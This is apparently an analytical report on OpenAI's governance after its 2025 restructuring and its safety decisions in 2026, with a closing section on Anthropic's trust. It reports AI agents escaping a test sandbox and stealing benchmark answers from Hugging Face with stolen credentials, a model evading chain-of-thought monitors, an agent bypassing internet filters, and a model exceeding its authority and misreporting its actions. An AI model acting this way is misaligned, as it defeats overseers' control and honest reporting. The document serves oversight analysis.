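Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, quickly warned of "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He feared that a richly funded nonprofit would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", and he wanted the mission to guide the PBC's decisions on matters such as pricing and safety measures. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* makes the opponents' legal case. OpenAI's articles commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, which is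 not the same as building AGI. In the campaign's view, a nonprofit that gave up control for a larger endowment would breach its duty to the public even if it did a lot of good with the money, because control over how AGI is developed was its means of pursuing its purpose.

Both attorneys general were already investigating. Rob Bonta's office in California had apparently started in the first half of 2024, since the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an inquiry of a year and a half. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of a planned conversion, before OpenAI had announced one. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*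 (2025).

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the chair, credited civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two offices, while Jennings's department said it and Bonta had prompted the decision. Neither official had gone to court, and they probably didn't need to, because few investors would put billions into shares whose creation a state might challenge. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta, in reply to a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The nonprofit would control the new PBC and own a large part of it, which would give the nonprofit technology and money for its programs.

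Not For Private Gain, which opposed the revision, pointed out in a letter of 12 May that the new company's directors would not have to put the mission first unless OpenAI wrote that duty into the company's charter. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the attorneys general to reject a proposal for a $100 billion stake altogether. It argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

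The attorneys general spent the summer negotiating over that gap, but according to Fortune (2025), the chief obstacle to completing the change was nearly a year of talks with Microsoft, which reportedly caused considerable tension.

### What the Foundation owns and what it controls

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models once an independent panel has verified them, and gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing.

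The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of new shares grows with the price. If the number of existing shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. That is plausible, since Anthropic reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would yield, so outsiders can't tell whether it makes up for the nonprofit's surrendered right to all profit above the investors' caps.

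Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argues that the shareholding serves the mission because the Foundation will have more to give away as the company succeeds. The Foundation initially promised $25 billion for health and for technical work on making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation has a reason to prefer speed, because it will be rewarded if the share price rises tenfold in 15 years, while it also decides whether to halt a release.

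The Foundation controls the company through its Class N common stock rather than its 26% stake. Only the Foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. An ordinary stake shrinks whenever the company sells new shares, but the Foundation's power to appoint directors would continue after a stock market listing as long as it kept its Class N shares and the company's charter still gave them that right.

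Shareholders other than the Foundation can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes are proportional to ownership, these shareholders, who held 74% of the company in October 2025, would need about nine-tenths of their combined votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. Because the Foundation would choose the replacements, this power is useful mainly as a warning to directors whom investors find too cautious.

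The changes become clearer next to the older structure and the abandoned plan. The comparison here largely follows Not For Private Gain's.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints all directors; its committee can halt releases |
| Mission and profit | Mission first in every decision | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; balance elsewhere |
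| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Shares worth a reported $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond safety decisions |
| Attorneys general | Supervised the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost no reach into the business | Supervise the Foundation's powers and enforce their agreements |

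### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's promises appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with 28 clauses, and in a Statement of No Objection that Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued on similar conditions. Both attorneys general promised not to oppose the deal, but neither approved it.

The most important conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI's board set up in May 2024 with Altman among its members. In September 2024 Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. A written resolution of 15 September 2024 defines the committee's authority, which includes overseeing safety practices in the development and deployment of models. Under the memorandum, the SSC stays with the Foundation and keeps that authority. The company must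 also sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

The SSC's strongest power comes from clause 11, which lets it require safety measures and even stop the release of a model that has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe enough. An internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Clause 11 lets the committee act on dangers that the thresholds underrate or omit, so a chief executive can't answer its doubts just by pointing out that the model passed.

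Two other limits on this power are harder to judge. Clause 11 mentions halting a release, while the committee's general oversight extends to development. The contract determines whether the committee could also stop a training run or the use of a model inside OpenAI, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution. It has also not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

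The chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. He may attend every meeting of that board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This is an improvement on 2022, when the nonprofit's directors learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. But the clause only entitles him to information the directors receive, so if managers kept a problem from the company's board, as the 2023 directors accused Altman of doing, the chair would not learn of it this way.

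Clause 13 may help, because it obliges the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research and model access that the Foundation reasonably requests. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation is therefore at least as responsible as the company if the committee is understaffed.

### What directors may weigh

Clause 8 answers the objection that opponents raised in May. On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The clause relies on Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate code, which lets a charter depart from the usual rules on how a board manages a company.

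An ordinary PBC's board may weigh $2 billion in lost sales against three more months of tests. OpenAI's directors must ignore the $2 billion on a safety question, but they could still decide against the tests for the sake of the mission. OpenAI has long held that it needs revenue to pursue its mission, and a director could sincerely believe that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. This reasoning complies with the rule if it is based on humanity's interest rather than the shareholders'. A court would find that distinction hard to enforce because it would have to determine the director's real motive.

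The rule also applies only to safety and security. When directors decide on prices, acquisitions or advertising, they apply the three-way balance of an ordinary PBC. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission.

### Notice and enforcement

Several clauses protect the structure. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must tell Bonta at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin until Bonta has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's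 expense. Delaware secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

The memorandum gives Bonta notice but no veto. If he disliked a proposal, he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The nonprofit has control only "so long as" it holds Class N shares, and the memorandum leaves its board free to relinquish them. Giving them up would very probably count as a change of control and trigger the notice, but the state would still have to show that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

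If OpenAI broke the agreement, Bonta could sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides accept as the place for disputes. The memorandum sets no fines and gives no rights to employees, researchers or the public. But it makes a case easier to prove, because Bonta can point to a specific promise, such as the annual public report on the company's progress towards its mission. Previously, he would have had to persuade a judge that the nonprofit's directors had neglected a broad charitable purpose. He can't be forced to accept weaker terms, because the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. He also made his promise not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and reserved all his rights.

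Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. These meetings should help him notice problems, but no information about them is public.

### Nine directors on two boards

Both states gave OpenAI a year to ensure that a second Foundation director, in addition to the SSC's chair, did not sit on the company's board. California's clause refers to a "current" Foundation director, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that an existing director would leave the company's board. It instead recruited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. However, recruiting him did not reduce the number of people on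 both boards, as moving an existing director would have.

The Foundation now has eleven directors. Kolter and Christiano sit only on its board, and the other nine, including Altman, also sit on the company's. If all eleven vote and a simple majority decides, six votes carry a motion, so Kolter and Christiano cannot pass or block anything by themselves. To dismiss a reckless company director, they would need support from four of the nine, who would be voting on a colleague's seat or their own. They would also need four of the nine to stop the Foundation from relinquishing its Class N shares. Either of them alone can force a meeting, because a Delaware board can act without one only if every director consents in writing.

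Removing Altman directly would be harder than in 2023. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could remove him. Altman is the only employee among the nine company directors, so six of the other eight would have to vote against him. Kolter and Christiano have no vote on the company's board.

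If the Foundation decides by simple majority, six of its eleven directors could get around the two-thirds rule by replacing the company directors who were protecting Altman. Kolter and Christiano count in that vote, so four company directors would be needed instead of six. The two-thirds rule also favors Altman less than it appears to, because it excludes employees. In 2023, all three non-employee directors voted to dismiss him, which would have met the new threshold without Sutskever's vote.

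The SSC seems able to halt a release without the full board. The memorandum gives that power to the committee, and no clause requires the other directors' approval. If Kolter and Christiano both sat on a committee of four, the other two members could not outvote them, though a tie would not produce a halt. In September 2024, Kolter's three colleagues on the SSC were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom also sit on the company's board. The same person may therefore hear at a company board meeting how much a release would earn, and then have to ignore it at an SSC meeting.

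The full board could still undo the committee's work indirectly by replacing its members. Six Foundation directors, all of them also company directors, could do this after the committee ordered a halt they opposed. Neither agreement protects seats on the SSC, beyond requiring that the chair stay off the company's board. The directors would have to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but that clause does not mention its membership. Delaware's broader notice requirement might cover replacing members.

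### The critics and the case for the agreement

OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Critics have since focused on the directors' own interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

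The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the pattern self-dealing, though no court has found that. The facts it lists still matter because the memorandum requires a majority of independent directors and lets the company's board decide who is independent. Every director but Altman qualifies if independence only means not being employed by the company. According to Not For Private Gain, business ties could affect most of them when the mission and the company's finances diverge. A director who runs a customer's business would be unremarkable at an ordinary listed company, but at OpenAI the same director also sits on the charity board that exists to overrule the company.

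Testimony at Musk's trial in 2026 added to doubts about whether the Foundation sees itself as an overseer. When asked whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor answered that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that does research "and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the Foundation does not run laboratories. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the SSC, although it had hired people to give money away.

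Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, views the settlement more favourably, Stokel-Walker reports. She considers its protections stronger than those of earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. She shares the worry about directors who sit on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and warns that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well they are governed. Not For Private Gain, which led the opposition, also calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but says it contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission.

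The agreement is clearly a stronger safeguard than the December 2024 plan. The comparison with the older structure is closer than it first appears. The nonprofit once had authority over everything, but its directors' most important use of that authority, dismissing the chief executive in November 2023, was reversed. The Foundation's authority is now narrower, but two attorneys general who do not depend on OpenAI's staff or investors can demand that its directors use it. Halting a release is also a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and is less likely to make the staff walk out. The agreement is weakest if the directors come to share the company's outlook, because they would not want to use the committee's powers and an attorney general would learn of the danger too late.

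### Musk's lawsuit and who can hold a charity to its word

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, tried to enforce its founding promise by suing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He mainly claimed breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that the defendants had used his charitable donations for private profit. He sought damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions, The Decoder (2026) reported.

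The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The three claims had cut-off dates in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors concluded that any harm to him had come earlier, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it.

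Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has a separate appeal there against OpenAI, about trade secrets. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would struggle on appeal, because when the time limit expired is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

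Musk asked a court to remove a director and unwind a corporate structure, remedies that a state would normally seek on the public's behalf. A ruling on the merits might have settled how far a donor can go in seeking them. There are good reasons to let donors do this, because an attorney general may be busy or prefer to negotiate a settlement, and Musk's case led to the release of documents and sworn testimony that neither agreement requires OpenAI to publish. There are also good reasons for caution, because Musk owns a rival developer and has more to gain from OpenAI's ruin than a public official would. He had also proposed taking control of OpenAI himself in 2018, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

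The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, and the memorandum does not affect other people's claims. But the time limit for a donor to sue can start running years before a charity's final change of form. In Musk's case, it had expired on all three claims before the 2025 restructuring that he wanted the court to undo. OpenAI's shareholders can sue over the balance between mission and profit if they own enough stock. Everyone else depends on Bonta, Jennings and their successors choosing to enforce the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity.

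## OpenAI's safety committee in 2026: incidents, pauses and a cancelled release

In July 2026, less than nine months after the agreement with California, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice, released the first model it rated at its highest danger level, and cancelled the release of the next one. The SSC exists to oversee decisions like these, but very little is public about its role in them.

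### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two levels. A model at the High level significantly worsens an existing route to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

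Staff test each new frontier model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group judges which level the model has reached and whether the safeguards are good enough. Altman or his delegate can reject its recommendation and accept the remaining risk.

The group depends on the chief executive, whom it advises. He or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. He or his delegate can also decide without consulting the group. This arrangement is reasonable for a panel of experts, but it means that nobody outside management has a say until a matter reaches the SSC.

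Under the framework, the SSC has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports, while the full board may reverse a decision. The memorandum with California later gave the committee its own power to halt a release. The framework doesn't require the committee's consent, so if its members raise no objection, the model is released. The memorandum's "effective approval right" may be stronger, depending on the unpublished contract. If the committee has to object to a release rather than approve it, it needs to hear about problems early.

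OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to satisfy Californian and European law, leaves this process in place. The company must present to the SSC any material changes to the framework. Its procedure for safety incidents covers detection, investigation and reports to the authorities, but does not include notifying the committee.

### The July breach

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. The test measured how well the models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals to see their full ability.

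The models were supposed to reach the internet only through an internal server that fetched software packages. They found a flaw in that server that its maker did not know about, and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an open internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and other unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database.

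A veto over releases could not have prevented this, because all of the models were running inside the company and one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Whether the committee could have ordered the test to stop depends on the same contract.

To act, OpenAI's safety committee would also have needed to know about the problem. In late May, an internal team noticed that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nothing public shows that anyone told the committee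 about either warning at the time.

In July, after the breach, OpenAI wrote that the SSC was overseeing its review of the incident, and that the company was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects. A week later it promised to go through the completed review with both the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 of the committee doing its job, but it doesn't show how closely the committee was involved. Management chose the controls, OpenAI gave no date for the first briefing, and "oversight" could mean anything from close questioning to reading a summary.

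OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to study what the agents had done. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers the attack but not the earlier warnings, for which outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page report. How staff handled those warnings matters more for judging the company's governance than how the agents carried out the attack.

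### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

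OpenAI's rules arguably required more. Under the 2025 framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework set out detailed safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI had expected to revise it before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before it did so. OpenAI then let some Astra training and testing continue under the new controls and kept the rest on hold.

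In OpenAI's defence, on 7 August it had only a suspicion, and it was writing stricter requirements as it went. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. If it had followed that practice here, the halt would have applied from 7 August. An independent committee's ruling on whether "halt" allows work to continue under improvised rules would be valuable. Neither August post mentions the SSC or names the person who ordered the pause.

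OpenAI wrote that the work had caused great expense and delays to its research, and that the new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models consumed. If the monitoring system now flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the staff on call had needed a reason to stop a test. The new rule is probably a better day-to-day safeguard than a committee of directors, but management made it and can drop it.

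Former OpenAI director Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means developers giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. The article adds that nothing guarantees developers will do this, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. It also lists recent departures from OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Outside directors rely on people like these to tell them when something is wrong.

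### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The release was less restricted than headlines suggested. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that the model went first to selected organisations and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

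Much of the evidence favoured release. In tests with prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap, based on the Hugging Face breach, that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

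OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. But Astra had more control over that text than its predecessor and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a fair answer, but a cautious overseer could still have asked for another month to study this weakness in one of the main safeguards.

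The committee can halt a release over a doubt like this, but there is no public record of whether its members discussed it. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, briefed reporters before the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The framework gave the decision to Altman or his delegate, but OpenAI did not identify who made it in either of its September posts.

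### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September, six days after the release, so he had no vote on it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk that rapid AI progress leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

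Christiano's argument begins with the possibility that AI may soon do AI research without people. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Each improvement would then make the automated researchers better and more numerous, and he thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. His second step is that developers reward AI agents for results, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that only correlate with the reward. He regards the recent incidents as evidence that this risk is not just theoretical.

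He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", partly by slowing development where necessary. He says his appointment neither endorses nor criticises the company's practices. He wants the world to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard by which the SSC's own work is hard to judge.

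Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, Stokel-Walker reports, so he can hear what the directors hear before a release. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, has the same role. In his statement, Christiano does not discuss the observer seat or any matters from which he would recuse himself. A list of those matters would be important because his value to the committee lies in his ties to the small field of AI safety research.

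He brings technical knowledge and has said he is willing to slow down. But he had just joined the body he was writing about. He described his role as providing "expertise and assistance", and said he was encouraged by how seriously the rest of the board and the leadership took the issue. We can't tell from this how he would vote if they disagreed with him.

### The second pause and the shelved model

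The next pause came within two weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the filters on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Both explanations could be true. Neither account mentions an order from the SSC.

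On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than GPT-6 Astra, meaning it gave up less easily, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users truthfully what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents the decision as the company's own.

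Jain's reasons concerned the model's conduct, not how dangerous its abilities were. A model that is no better at cyberattacks than its predecessor can still be unsafe to release if it exceeds its instructions and hides that it did so. Management therefore seems to have used the kind of discretion that the memorandum gives the SSC. Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it, and no public account names the person who did.

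Cancelling the release hurt OpenAI commercially, but probably only modestly. OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays a CNBC report. The company did not tell ITPro whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Most of the incidents OpenAI admitted in 2026 came from internal testing, and keeping a model from customers does not reduce that risk.

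Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that no private company should decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) partly addresses this objection, and would do so better if OpenAI had reported that the committee took part in the decision.

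### A critics' report card

The *OpenAI Report Card*, in which critics assess the agreement's first year, is unsigned, but it mentions that they wrote to Bonta in May 2026 to complain that the board structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight. It starts from the view that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Its written grade for nonprofit control is that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent. On safety, it accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams.

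Besides the Cerebras contract, the assessment describes talks to buy power from the energy company Helion, in which Altman holds a stake of about $1.7 billion. It puts his total holdings in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also reports that Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face breach, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October.

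The claim that OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring conflicts with the same source's detailed account, which spreads the closures over about two years. One of the four, the AGI Readiness team, closed at the end of 2024, well before the agreement. The claim that the agents escaped "undetected" is also wrong, because staff had noticed models reaching the internet in May. This is worse for OpenAI than an undetected escape, because the tests continued after staff saw the problem.

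The paper also notes that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the breach. The timing looks bad, but the paper doesn't show that the team would have handled the June alert differently. OpenAI did drop an explicit reference to safety from the wording of its mission, but the charter's rule that safety questions be decided on the mission alone is a stronger legal protection than the old phrase.

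OpenAI says it responded seriously. It delayed Astra, accepted slower research and higher computing costs, and brought in outside investigators. It had deliberately switched off its normal safeguards for the July test, and its later testing suggested that they would have prevented the breach. The *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that the company has also asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. None of this addresses the charge about Altman's investments, and much of it relies on OpenAI's own testing.

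The paper also raises the SSC's staffing, repeating an earlier warning from Not For Private Gain about how much a handful of part-time directors can do. This may be its most important point. In five months OpenAI's staff handled two escape warnings, a breach, two pauses and a disputed threshold, and directors with other jobs would have struggled to follow all of it without their own staff.

### Did the committee cause the restraint?

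OpenAI's public statements and the press reports about them assign the committee a part in only one of these episodes.

| Episode in 2026 | Who explained it in public | Recorded part of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the July breach | OpenAI, no individual named as deciding | Oversaw the review; received regular briefings |
| August training pause | OpenAI, no individual named as deciding | None |
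| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Amelia Glaese, in a briefing beforehand | None |
| September pause | OpenAI, no individual named as deciding | None |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain | None |

OpenAI has not published the date on which the committee first heard about any of them.

The committee may have acted even where the last column is blank. Committees usually work in private, and a manager who expects a refusal may withdraw a proposal before a vote. The July briefings could have led to the August pause, but OpenAI would then have had good reason to disclose it, since it was under investigation and its critics were calling the committee a formality.

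Any of three other factors could have produced the same pauses without the SSC. OpenAI had committed in 2025 to stop at the Critical level. An embarrassing breach had drawn regulators' attention while the company was preparing to go public. Some of its leaders also seem to believe what they say about the danger, and Altman had endorsed a call from Anthropic's leaders to slow development.

The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that OpenAI's managers were willing to slow down, at a real sacrifice, after they became alarmed by their own systems. Nobody has seen the committee stop managers who wanted to go ahead, which is what the attorneys general gave it the power to do. The committee also did not have to restrain an ambitious chief executive in 2026, since Altman or his delegate kept the final say on every release and publicly favoured restraint.

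The warnings of May and June are clearer evidence against the arrangement, because they were the committee's best chance to prevent harm and there is no sign that they reached it. Bonta is well placed to find out whether they did, since his office meets regularly with OpenAI's managers and the Foundation's directors. His office should first ask them when the SSC learned that models were getting out.

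## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from 2023 to mid-2026: its design and its record

As far as the terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) are public, its trustees elect most of the company's directors but cannot halt anything themselves. The board can halt any model release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can stop a release but cannot choose who runs the company. How much protection the Trust gives depends on whom the trustees choose and on whether shareholders can take that choice away from them.

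### Why Anthropic wanted a shareholder with no stake

The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company used the intervening time to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and for suitable members. In 2023, at the close of a later funding round, it amended its charter and replaced the committee with a trust.

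Anthropic reasoned that directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to put safety ahead of profit but still answer only to shareholders, and that many companies also pay them partly in shares. It therefore created what it calls "a different kind of stockholder", which votes on directors and has no financial interest in the share price.

Anthropic thinks corporate governance matters more for AI than for most products because of externalities, the effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. The public cannot bargain with a company as its customers and suppliers can. Anthropic expects advanced AI to have very large externalities, including threats to national security and to humanity as a whole, and it argues that the law has not yet adapted. It does not expect the trustees to intervene in daily business, where it sees little conflict between safety and sales. It wants them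 for rarer questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks before they try to be first to market.

According to Morley and colleagues, the company's outside lawyers, the founders also believe that safety and commercial success go together, and that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This is partly true, because a company that can't afford to build the most capable models can't study them closely either. But the belief is convenient for a company that needs investors, and a trustee who holds it will seldom find a reason to object to growth.

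### What the trustees can do

The Trust's power comes from Class T common stock, which nobody else holds. This stock lets the trustees elect and remove a fixed number of directors, but gives them no vote on most other matters and no share of the profits. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a reading of the company's charter by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 shares into one in September 2026. This changed nothing of substance, since the voting right belongs to the class however many shares it contains.

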